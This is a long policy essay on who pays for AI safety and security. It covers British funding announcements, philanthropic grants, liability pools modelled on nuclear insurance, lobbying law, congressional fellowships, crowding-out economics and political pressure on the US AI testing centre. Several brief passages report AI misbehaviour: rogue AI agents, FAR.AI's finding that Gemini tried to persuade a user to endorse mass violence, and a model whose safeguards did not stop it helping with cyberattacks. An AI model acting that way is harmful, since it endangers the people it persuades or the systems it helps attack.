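Companies and volunteers therefore found the flaws, wrote the fix and blocked many of the attacks. Governments mostly protected their own websites and warned everyone else. A little more private money could make such software safer. Hiring three more security engineers for PHP at $300,000 a year each would cost $4.5 million over five years. In 2014, researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption program that had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies responded that year by setting up a fund for such projects.

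A software fix protects a machine only after someone installs it. IBTimes UK reported that scans had found about 884,000 internet-facing machines running PHP 8.1 or older, versions that no longer get regular updates. Some of their owners may not know the machines exist. A donor can offer free help, but generally can't change a stranger's server without permission. In 2021 an American court let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked Microsoft Exchange servers without telling the owners first. A volunteer who did the same would probably have committed a crime. The FBI did not, however, repair the flaws that had let the hackers in.

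Governments can also impose duties on the owners of essential services. A British bill would regulate data centres and large IT suppliers as essential services and require them to report security incidents within 24 hours, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* (2026). The £210 million in the title is for a separate government plan, announced in January, to protect public services.

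### What Britain announced

On 24 October, three days after the PHP fix, HM Treasury set out five sums for AI security as part of a wider AI package.

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120M | Testing new AI systems, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100M | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Surveillance and countermeasures | £65M | Stronger disease surveillance, and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens |
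| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70M | AI tools that look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60M | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25M fund for British companies |

The total is £415 million, or about $556 million. HM Treasury did not give a period for any of the five items, although it gave one for a smaller item in the package, £23 million over three years for research on AI's economic effects. Four days later, the Budget described the £60 million only as paying for the "first phase" of the Cyber Shield, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

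Annual spending depends heavily on the missing dates. If UK AISI's £120 million covers the three financial years left in the current spending plans, it adds £40 million a year to the planned £60 million. If the institute gets it all in one year, that year's budget triples. The full £415 million could be spent in a single year or spread over enough years to come to less than £100 million a year.

The £65 million is small for its purpose. *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas and colleagues, 2018) estimated that taking one vaccine candidate from laboratory work to mid-stage human trials would cost $31–68 million if nothing failed. Allowing for failures, getting at least one that far would cost $319–469 million. Britain's £65 million is about $87 million, and part of it is for surveillance, so it could speed up a few promising projects but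 can't pay for a new vaccine from start to finish. The AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up both detection and drug development. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government wants philanthropists to support it as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million, largely as credits for using their models.

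The vulnerability centre is limited instead by the work of repairing what it finds. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had already used AI to find 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the public sector (Paul, *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*). Better tools will find more, and someone has to repair each one. The staff who would help are also busy responding to attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the number the year before (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*).

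The Budget also put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. A private group could do much of the technical investigation, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack. But they had to wait for OpenAI to invite them, and a public unit could have the same problem unless Parliament gives it legal powers as well as money.

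### What private funders have disclosed

Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. The 2026 figure, about £112 million, is more than the British government's contribution to its new laboratory. The announcement doesn't break the totals down by surveillance, vaccines, protective equipment and other work. Some of the grants probably run for several years, as Coefficient Giving's AI grants often do.

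In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience" together, without saying how much each would get or by when. It had still not listed its resilience grants by 1 November, so outsiders could not tell whether the money was for software security, biological defence or something else, or whether it duplicated work funded by Coefficient Giving or Britain.

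Private funders can match a medium-sized government programme. Two older cases show what happens when a defence costs several hundred million dollars or more.

### The asteroid telescope

Asteroid defence is a global public good, because a telescope that finds an asteroid on course for Earth helps every country. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020, but it did not provide the money for a suitable space telescope.

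The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit founded by former astronauts and scientists, decided to build one itself. In 2012 it announced Sentinel, an infrared telescope that would orbit closer to the Sun than Earth does and look outward for asteroids that are hard to see from the ground. The foundation expected the project to cost about $450 million. It needed to raise $30–40 million a year, but raised about $1.6 million in 2013. NASA had agreed to let Sentinel send data through NASA's deep-space antennas, but ended that agreement in 2015 after the project missed its deadlines. B612 later abandoned the telescope.

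NASA was slow too. Its scientists had been proposing a similar telescope since 2006, but the proposals kept losing funding competitions to missions with more scientific appeal. NASA didn't commit to building NEO Surveyor until 2022, 17 years after Congress's instruction. It committed to a cost of $1.2 billion and a launch by June 2028.

Private donors could have paid the $450 million for B612's Sentinel telescope, though people sometimes cite its failure as proof that only a state can pay for protection on this scale. That sum is less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, and the W. M. Keck Foundation paid most of the cost of two of the world's largest telescopes, in Hawaii. Sentinel failed because no donor who could afford it wanted it enough. Some may have expected NASA to pay in the end, which would have been a kind of crowding out. The Keck telescopes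 also gave their donor an added incentive, its name on an observatory.

B612's budget may have been too low as well. NASA's mission, which has a different design, costs nearly three times as much. If Sentinel's costs had grown to match, B612 would have had to find another $750 million or write off the donations it had already spent, whereas NASA could ask Congress for more money.

### The promise to buy vaccine

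Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, and in the early 2000s they killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries. Companies were close to finishing vaccines that would work there, but hesitated to build enough factory capacity. Once a company has built a factory, buyers know it will accept any price that covers the cost of making another dose, so the company may never recover the cost of the factory.

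An advance purchase commitment solves this by fixing the price before the company builds. In 2007 six funders promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccine. Italy pledged $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. The countries receiving the vaccine and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, paid a base price of up to $3.50 for every dose, and the funders' money added $3.50 for each of a company's early doses.

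GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. That was 15 percent of the programme's target of 200 million doses a year, so each company could claim 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. The money ran out after

$225 million ÷ $3.50 ≈ 64 million doses,

and the company had to supply the other 236 million at the base price or less. If it delivered nothing, it got nothing.

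*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the programme helped to immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Nobody can say how many of those children the companies would have reached anyway. The vaccines were nearly ready in 2007, so the programme is better evidence that such a promise can expand production than that it can lead to an invention. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, thought the companies were being paid too much for products that already sold well in rich countries.

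The Gates Foundation provided only a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion for the vaccine programme, but it could have afforded all of it. Companies have since made a similar commitment without any government. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and others committed $925 million to buy carbon removal, much of which nobody could yet supply. Governments contributed more to the vaccine programme by paying for doses after the bonus ended than by funding the bonus. At $3.50 each, the 300 million doses in one company's contract cost about $1.05 billion, more than four times its bonus. Gavi gets most of its money from governments, although the Gates Foundation is one of its main donors.

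Funders could use the same arrangement for defences against engineered diseases. They could promise to buy ten million respirators that filter 99 percent of particles and stay usable for 20 years, and let any manufacturer compete. A foundation can make its promise credible by putting the money in a separate account. But if an attack came, people would need far more than ten million respirators, and governments would have to buy the rest. The arrangement is harder to use for vaccines, because funders must specify in advance what they will pay for and nobody knows which pathogen an attacker would choose.

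### The state as insurer of last resort

Some attacks will succeed and some accidents will happen despite these defences, and someone has to compensate the victims. American nuclear power shows how private insurance and public money can be combined to cover an accident too large for any one company to pay for.

In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if they might owe far more. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million beyond the private insurance and freed the companies from liability above the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced the public money for commercial reactors with money from the industry.

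Compensation for a large accident now comes from three sources in turn:

1. The operator's private insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. All operators of large reactors then contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they run, wherever the accident happened. This brings the total to about $16 billion.
3. If that is too little, Congress has promised to do whatever it judges necessary to compensate the public, which could mean spending taxpayers' money or charging the industry more.

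The government is therefore the insurer of last resort, but it has not said how much it would pay. It might have to pay a great deal. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, decontamination and soil storage after the Fukushima accident at 13.5 trillion yen (about $117 billion), roughly seven times the American total.

A similar pool for AI would partly fix the problem of suing a developer that can't pay. Suppose five developers each had to contribute up to $1 billion after an accident at any of them. If one released the model with a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion accident, the victims could recover the full amount. But that developer's expected cost would be only $10 million, so it would release the model anyway. The other four would together face an expected cost of $40 million and earn nothing from the release, so they would want the right to inspect the model or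 to keep a careless company out of the pool.

Nuclear operators inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams visit every American nuclear plant. They do this partly because they share the bill for an accident, and also because an accident at any plant turns the public against the others.

A foundation could set up a compensation fund for AI accidents, but even if every private funder gave it a year's money, it would hold about $1.85 billion, a ninth of the nuclear pool. Only a state can require developers to contribute, which matters because the most careless ones have the least interest in joining. A state is also the only body that can borrow tens of billions of dollars the week after a disaster.

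A drawback of limiting liability is that companies don't pay in full for the worst accidents they might cause. Congress gave nuclear operators this protection, but a regulator can refuse them a licence or shut down their reactors. The United States has no such regulator for AI models, so the same protection would give the richest developers less reason to be careful than they have now.

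## Private money that works through governments

Only a state can force a careless developer to pay into a compensation fund or to withdraw an unsafe model from the market. A donor who wants either outcome has to influence the people with that authority. Donors can pay for research that officials will read, campaign for sympathetic politicians, lend staff to a government office, or give an agency tools and computing power.

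### Research and advocacy

Think tanks employ people to work out what a law should contain and explain it to legislators. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes two Open Philanthropy grants to the RAND Corporation in spring 2023, $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity.

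That April, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI systems. He said about 40 congressional staff from both parties had seen it. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Two other senators put licensing into a legislative framework. Three years later, Congress has not passed a licensing law. RAND says its funders have no influence on its findings.

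Officials' interest in AI safety also comes and goes. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, but at the Paris summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests three responses. Advocates can try to persuade officials or the public. They can propose measures that also serve a goal officials already have, such as faster vaccine development, provided this benefit is real. Or they can draft laws in advance and wait for an incident to change minds.

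The last of these suits a foundation because it can pay a team to work on an unpopular subject for years. But a finished draft still needs a politician who wants to use it. When the incidents of summer 2026 changed minds, the White House produced a one-page accord that let each company set the terms of its outside audits.

Advocacy appeals to donors because a small grant might affect a large public budget. In the first half of 2026 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank where Whittlestone works. The grant funded polling and press work to defend UK AISI, which Founders Pledge thought was politically vulnerable (*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). In October the government promised UK AISI another £120 million (about $161 million). If the campaign made that decision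 even 0.1 percentage points more likely, it raised the institute's expected funding by about $161,000. But nobody can measure so small an effect, and the attack on Hugging Face and the PHP flaws may have been enough to persuade ministers.

### What American tax law allows

How much an American funder can spend on politics depends on its legal form. A private foundation is a charity that gets most of its money from one family or company. Good Ventures, through which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz do much of their giving, is an example. A private foundation owes a 20 percent tax on any money it spends on a candidate's campaign or on lobbying, which tax law defines as trying to influence specific legislation. The tax rises to 100 percent if the foundation doesn't correct the mistake.

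The exceptions allow a good deal of policy work. A foundation can publish a balanced study that reaches a conclusion about a bill, and give technical advice to a committee that asks for it in writing. It can support a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. Asking an agency to use powers it already has doesn't count as lobbying under these rules, so a foundation could pay people to urge the Commerce Department to write a testing standard.

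| Who spends the money | Lobbying | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Heavily taxed, with the exceptions above | Heavily taxed |
| Public charity, which has many donors | Up to $1M a year under an optional formula | Forbidden |
| Social welfare group | Unlimited | Allowed if it is not the group's main activity |
| Individual citizen | Unlimited | $3,500 to a candidate per election in 2025–26; unlimited independent spending |

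Under the optional formula, a public charity can spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying, and smaller shares of the rest. A charity with a budget of $5 million can spend $400,000. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million.

Donors who want to lobby without these limits can give to a social welfare group, but they lose a tax deduction that could be worth about a third of the gift. Money already in a foundation is harder to redirect. Moskovitz can spend his personal fortune on elections, but not the money he has given to Good Ventures.

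### Election spending

An individual who wants to spend millions on an election usually gives to a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. In 2022 a committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, spent more than $10 million backing Carrick Flynn in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and was campaigning on pandemic prevention, lost with about half as many votes as the winner.

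Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. They found more persuasion in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. Flynn's race was a primary, so his backers' spending was more likely to persuade voters than it would have been in a general election.

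Political spending may have more effect by worrying politicians already in office. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost. The next year Congress passed the industry's first major law with votes from both parties. Brown might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump won Ohio easily, but other senators had reason to worry that the industry would spend against them too.

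Donors who want stricter AI rules face well-funded opposition. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology investors and the president of OpenAI, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stricter rules. Companies gain directly from defeating a rule, while most of the people who would benefit from safer models will never contribute to a campaign for them.

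### Fellows in government offices

A donor can instead fund people who advise elected politicians. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Most fellows work on AI or biotechnology. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022.

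Donors can't simply raise federal salaries to private levels, because it is generally a crime for an outsider to top up an executive-branch official's pay. But the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit lend an employee to the government, usually for up to two years with the option of two more, and keep paying their salary. While on loan, the employee must follow most of the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to officials.

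By October 2023 Horizon had fellows in the offices of the three senators leading work on AI laws with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed AI licensing. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would be involved in drafting legislation.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon masked the connection to Open Philanthropy, and called for full disclosure. Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, feared that the funding would lead Congress to neglect present harms such as biased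 systems and lost privacy, and that licensing would protect the biggest companies from competition. Venkatasubramanian also thought Congress might act on AI only once, so a wrong choice of subject would be hard to correct.

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that the rules it was accused of promoting would cost the largest developers most. Several congressional offices said that the senator or permanent staff made the decisions. Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy also pointed out that other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows.

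The critics had some evidence against these denials. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said candidates need not share any particular worldview. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from its first funder. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on later tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Another $14 million came through two charities that mostly pass on other people's donations, so the first funder's true share could be higher.

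Nobody has shown that a fellow wrote a donor's preferred clause into a bill, and the licensing law that Raji feared never passed. But Stretton's objection doesn't depend on a bad result. If Congress adopted his rule, a donor with views on AI could pay for experts on any subject except AI, and Congress would have to hire AI experts itself. Zwetsloot says he would prefer that, and hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary. Skaggs's demand for disclosure is easier to meet, and would let a senator's constituents judge for themselves.

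Some fellows move onto the public payroll. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review written for donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Many presumably wanted such a career before they applied.

### Giving money to an agency

US officials who receive money for the government must pay it into the Treasury unless a law lets their agency keep it. The Constitution leaves public spending to Congress, and an agency that could raise its own money would escape that control. Without such a law, a donor who thought the US testing centre needed $100 million a year could give $90 million, but the money would go into general revenue and the centre would have no more to spend than before.

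Many agencies are allowed to accept gifts, including the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Department. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Defense Department accepted $130 million from a donor towards soldiers' pay, or about $100 for each of the 1.3 million troops on active duty. Some lawyers doubted that its authority to accept gifts covered salaries that Congress had not funded.

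American law also limits what a donor's staff or contractors can do for an agency. Federal employees must perform "inherently governmental functions", which are tasks so closely tied to the public interest that only the government should do them. These include setting an agency's policy, directing its staff, conducting foreign relations and approving licences. If Congress created a licensing system for AI models, a nonprofit could design the tests, run them and write up the results, but an official would have to decide whether to grant the licence. An official who doesn't understand the tests may just follow the nonprofit's recommendation, so the agency still needs its own experts.

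### Tools that officials can use

Donors often find it easier to pay an outside group to make something an agency can use for free. Testers who run the same model on the same benchmark can get different scores, because they often don't record their settings in a common format. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 researchers, designed a standard format for these records. Founders Pledge says the US testing centre has adopted it. Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 for Eval Cards, a public dashboard that displays results in that format.

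The grant paid for the dashboard, so it doesn't explain why the centre adopted the format. But the case shows that a useful tool can cost little. Governments can adopt a shared format without appropriating money, and officials still make every decision. The format can't, however, get them access to a model that a developer wants to keep private.

Founders Pledge gave another $700,000 to two groups writing manipulation tests for the European AI Office. One of them, FAR.AI, had found that Google's Gemini would refuse a direct request to endorse mass violence but would try to persuade a user to endorse it. After hearing from FAR.AI, Google built its own tests and cut how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Grants like these could help the AI Office use its new powers. They also give the funder some influence over which risks the office examines first, because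 an understaffed office will tend to use the tests it already has.

### Gifts of models and computing power

Some of the largest gifts to public projects are in kind. OpenAI has promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing power and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Vetted scientists may get answers that safety filters would block for ordinary users. The Treasury can't buy this kind of access without a developer's consent.

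The companies are probably giving up less than the stated sums. If a company values credits at the price it charges customers, and each £1 of usage costs it 40p to provide, £100 million of credits costs it £40 million. The credits can't pay for salaries or laboratory equipment, and they can't be used on a rival's model. The laboratory can cover its other costs from £100 million of public money, but it would still have to rebuild some of its work if a company later withdrew a model.

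In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) sees the laboratory as part of a British strategy to create AI institutions outside existing departments. These institutions can probably combine public, corporate and charitable money more easily than a ministry can.

Nvidia's gift supports public policy without going to a government agency. Nvidia says it will provide $50 million of computing a year through British cloud providers that use its chips. Most of it is for AI safety and security researchers across Britain, with part reserved for Imperial College London and for laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $50 million would keep about 1,900 chips running all year. That is plenty for experiments on existing models but far too little to train a new frontier model.

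### When one funder's money replaces another's

Gifts like these may crowd out public spending. Economists have mostly studied the reverse, asking what donors do when a government starts to pay.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved a striking result in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Imagine two donors who each have $90 million to divide between themselves and AI safety. Each wants to maximise x × G, where x is what the donor keeps and G is the field's total funding from everyone. Taking the other's gift as fixed, each does best by giving until x equals G. If both give g, then

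90 − g = 2g,

so each gives $30 million and the field gets $60 million.

Now the government taxes each donor $10 million and spends the $20 million on AI safety. Each donor has $80 million left, and the field already has $20 million, so

80 − g = 2g + 20.

Each donor now gives $20 million, so with the government's $20 million the field still gets $60 million. The public programme has added nothing because the donors counted the tax as part of their gifts.

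The result depends on taxing only people who already give, and taking no more than they were giving. Most taxpayers give nothing to AI safety. If those taxpayers pay the $20 million instead of the donors, each donor keeps the full $90 million and gives about $23.3 million, and the field gets about $66.7 million. A third of the public money then adds to the field's total. The theorem also assumes that donors care only about the total. Someone who enjoys giving, or wants credit for a particular institute, will cut back less.

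The same arithmetic works if one of the two donors is a ministry with $90 million to divide between AI safety and other uses. Suppose the remaining donor raises a gift from $30 million to $40 million for reasons of their own. The ministry then solves

90 − g = g + 40,

and cuts its contribution from $30 million to $25 million. The field gains only half of the additional gift.

In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), James Andreoni and Abigail Payne tested how charities and their donors respond to government grants. They followed more than 8,000 American charities and compared each one's donations in years when it received more government money with years when it received less. Officials may favour charities whose donations are already rising or falling, so the economists relied on changes in grants caused by factors outside the charity, such as differences in government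 spending between places.

They estimated that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75 percent of the grant's value. Almost all of this happened because charities did less fundraising, which is a different process from the one in the theorem. For a grant of $10,000, a charity cut its fundraising costs by about $1,400 and lost about $7,300 in donations, which left it roughly $4,100 better off.

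Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith (2014) later compared British charities that won National Lottery grants with others that applied and failed. On average, the grants did not reduce the winners' other income, and small charities benefited most. The difference from the earlier 75 percent figure may reflect the kind of charity or grant, so that figure may not apply everywhere.

Neither study measures whether private gifts reduce public spending. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (2014), Garth Heutel used American nonprofits' tax returns to examine how grants and donations affect each other. He found strong evidence that government grants attracted private donations, perhaps because donors took a grant as a sign of quality. His estimates also suggested that private donations displaced government grants, but were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

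### The joint NSF programme

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on systems that learn from data and still behave safely in unfamiliar conditions. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on a forum for alignment researchers, says the invitation followed a year of negotiation and calls Open Philanthropy's support essential. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of the $20 million NSF planned to spend, and the other $15 million was to be public money.

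NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) gave the donor little control. NSF ran the reviews and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch, read anonymous reviews and receive the researchers' reports. Their employees could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Research teams could apply for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four if they also tested their ideas on a working system.

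NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. One studied how to keep a power grid safe during rare events, and another how to find rare situations in which a self-driving car would fail. Several more dealt with robots or other autonomous machines. Only two were mainly about generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. This is useful safety research, but Open Philanthropy said it made the grant because of the potential risks of advanced AI. If it had spent the $5 million directly, it could have chosen work closer to that concern.

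The gift probably changed what NSF funded. It is less clear whether it increased public spending, since Congress sets NSF's budget and the donor's $5 million did not oblige it to add $15 million. If NSF took its $15 million from other computer science programmes, research as a whole gained only the donor's $5 million, while safety research gained up to $20 million. Safety research gained less if NSF would have funded some of the same projects anyway.

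NSF has since joined DARPA in running AI Forge, whose second call for proposals closed to initial applications on 6 November 2026. Its awards of about $1.5 million last one year, according to Manifund, so they pay for research faster than the earlier grants did. Running the earlier programme may have made AI Forge easier for NSF staff to set up. But AI Forge began with an instruction from the White House, and the government might well have created it without Open Philanthropy's earlier gift.

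### Do gifts excuse governments from paying?

Private money does not appear to have crowded out American spending on the testing centre, although that spending stayed flat while Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety grew. The reason Representative Obernolte gave for withdrawing his proposed increase was that nobody could say exactly what the centre needed, not that donors were already paying for the work.

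Britain, by contrast, increased its spending. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's backing for UK AISI at £360 million, and the additional £120 million came later, in the same package as the companies' gifts to the biosecurity laboratory. Both governments could see private giving grow and could read METR's reports for free, but one kept its institute's budget flat and the other expanded it, so domestic politics probably mattered more than anything donors did.

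A private gift is most likely to replace public money when it covers a routine cost that an office would otherwise have to pay, such as a fellow's salary. A senator who gets a free AI adviser has less reason to ask Congress for a larger staff budget. Funding a new programme that officials had no plans to fund is safer, because there is less public spending to replace.

Donors can also put conditions on a gift, as Warren Buffett did with the nuclear fuel bank. A foundation could offer $20 million for a second round of the Alignment Project on condition that the British government matched it with new money. The foundation would at least learn whether ministers were willing to pay. The government could still cut another research budget by the same amount, so the foundation would have to ask for a commitment covering all of the government's safety spending.

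## Independence from companies, donors and politicians

A donor who attaches conditions to a gift gains some influence over the recipient, and politicians have even more influence over the agencies they fund. This influence does the most damage in testing, because a tester's approval is weak evidence that a model is safe if the tester would keep quiet about a dangerous one.

### CAISSI's year

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the US testing centre in April 2026. The White House had him resign four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that this happened after officials realised he had worked at Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

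In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's new order on AI and security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models for the government.

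Despite the halt, the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on 17 July. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Fall resigned the same month. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration did not say why. Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director.

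In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary to ask about the missing director and why the centre no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. National security is a poor explanation for that omission, because anyone can ask a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square and publish the answer. The GLM-5.2 assessment, by contrast, compared the model's hacking ability with that of a named American model, which an attacker might find useful.

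In October a White House official told the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. According to CNA, they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. On 8 November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

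Nobody has shown that an official changed or suppressed a particular finding. Critics quoted by AP fear that officials could do this, and that the administration might soften findings to please the industry. Without published reports, outsiders can't tell whether those fears are justified.

### The case for being close to the president

An independent tester is of little use if decision-makers don't consult it. In June, Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable days before the government forced Fable offline, but the results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. The president's senior staff, several cabinet members and some business leaders shaped it instead. The White House official who described the October move said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making.

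Supporters also think the move could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources, and his access to the president puts him in a good position to ask for them. The centre's funding has not changed so far.

A testing institute can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet in July the institute published a detailed account of its own failed experiment. But most of its findings embarrass companies, so it is harder to know how ministers would treat a finding that embarrassed them.

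In September US President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", so a report that an American model was dangerous would contradict him. His administration has brought the centre closer to the White House and restricted what it publishes. If the centre's officials had moved to the White House but could still publish, the government might have gained useful advice with little loss to the public.

### Putting the institutes into law

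The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June to advance H.R. 9363, which would write the American centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of its parent institute and perhaps give it more powers.

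In September ten members of the House, including the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

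The election may have improved the centre's prospects. Democrats won the House, and House Science Committee Democrats (2026) announced that Zoe Lofgren would seek to chair the committee. According to FedScoop, she had said she would support raising the centre's funding to $100 million. Some Republicans are sympathetic too. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the administration in *CAISI Letter* to let the centre publish its research where possible.

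Establishing the centre by law would make it harder to abolish. To protect its findings, the law would also have to specify who can dismiss the director and who decides what the centre publishes. Burns lost his job and the reports stopped without anyone trying to close the centre.

UK AISI has no founding statute either. It is part of the science ministry, so a minister could stop its reports or close it without asking Parliament. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a planned bill would make it an arm's-length body, but the government has not introduced one. Britain's institute has had a calmer year than America's because of choices British politicians made, not because it has stronger legal protection.

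### Donors who own parts of AI companies

Private funders have conflicts of interest too. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. If one of its grantees found a flaw in an OpenAI model and the news cut the company's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion. That is about five times what Manifund expects the foundation to spend on AI resilience in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the foundation's resilience team, co-founded OpenAI.

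The foundation that holds this stake also appoints OpenAI's directors, and its safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings about the company's internal tests. Most funders can only publish bad news about a model or press the company to respond, whereas this foundation could order a delay. It therefore has more power over OpenAI than any other donor, but because of its stake it also has more to lose by using that power.

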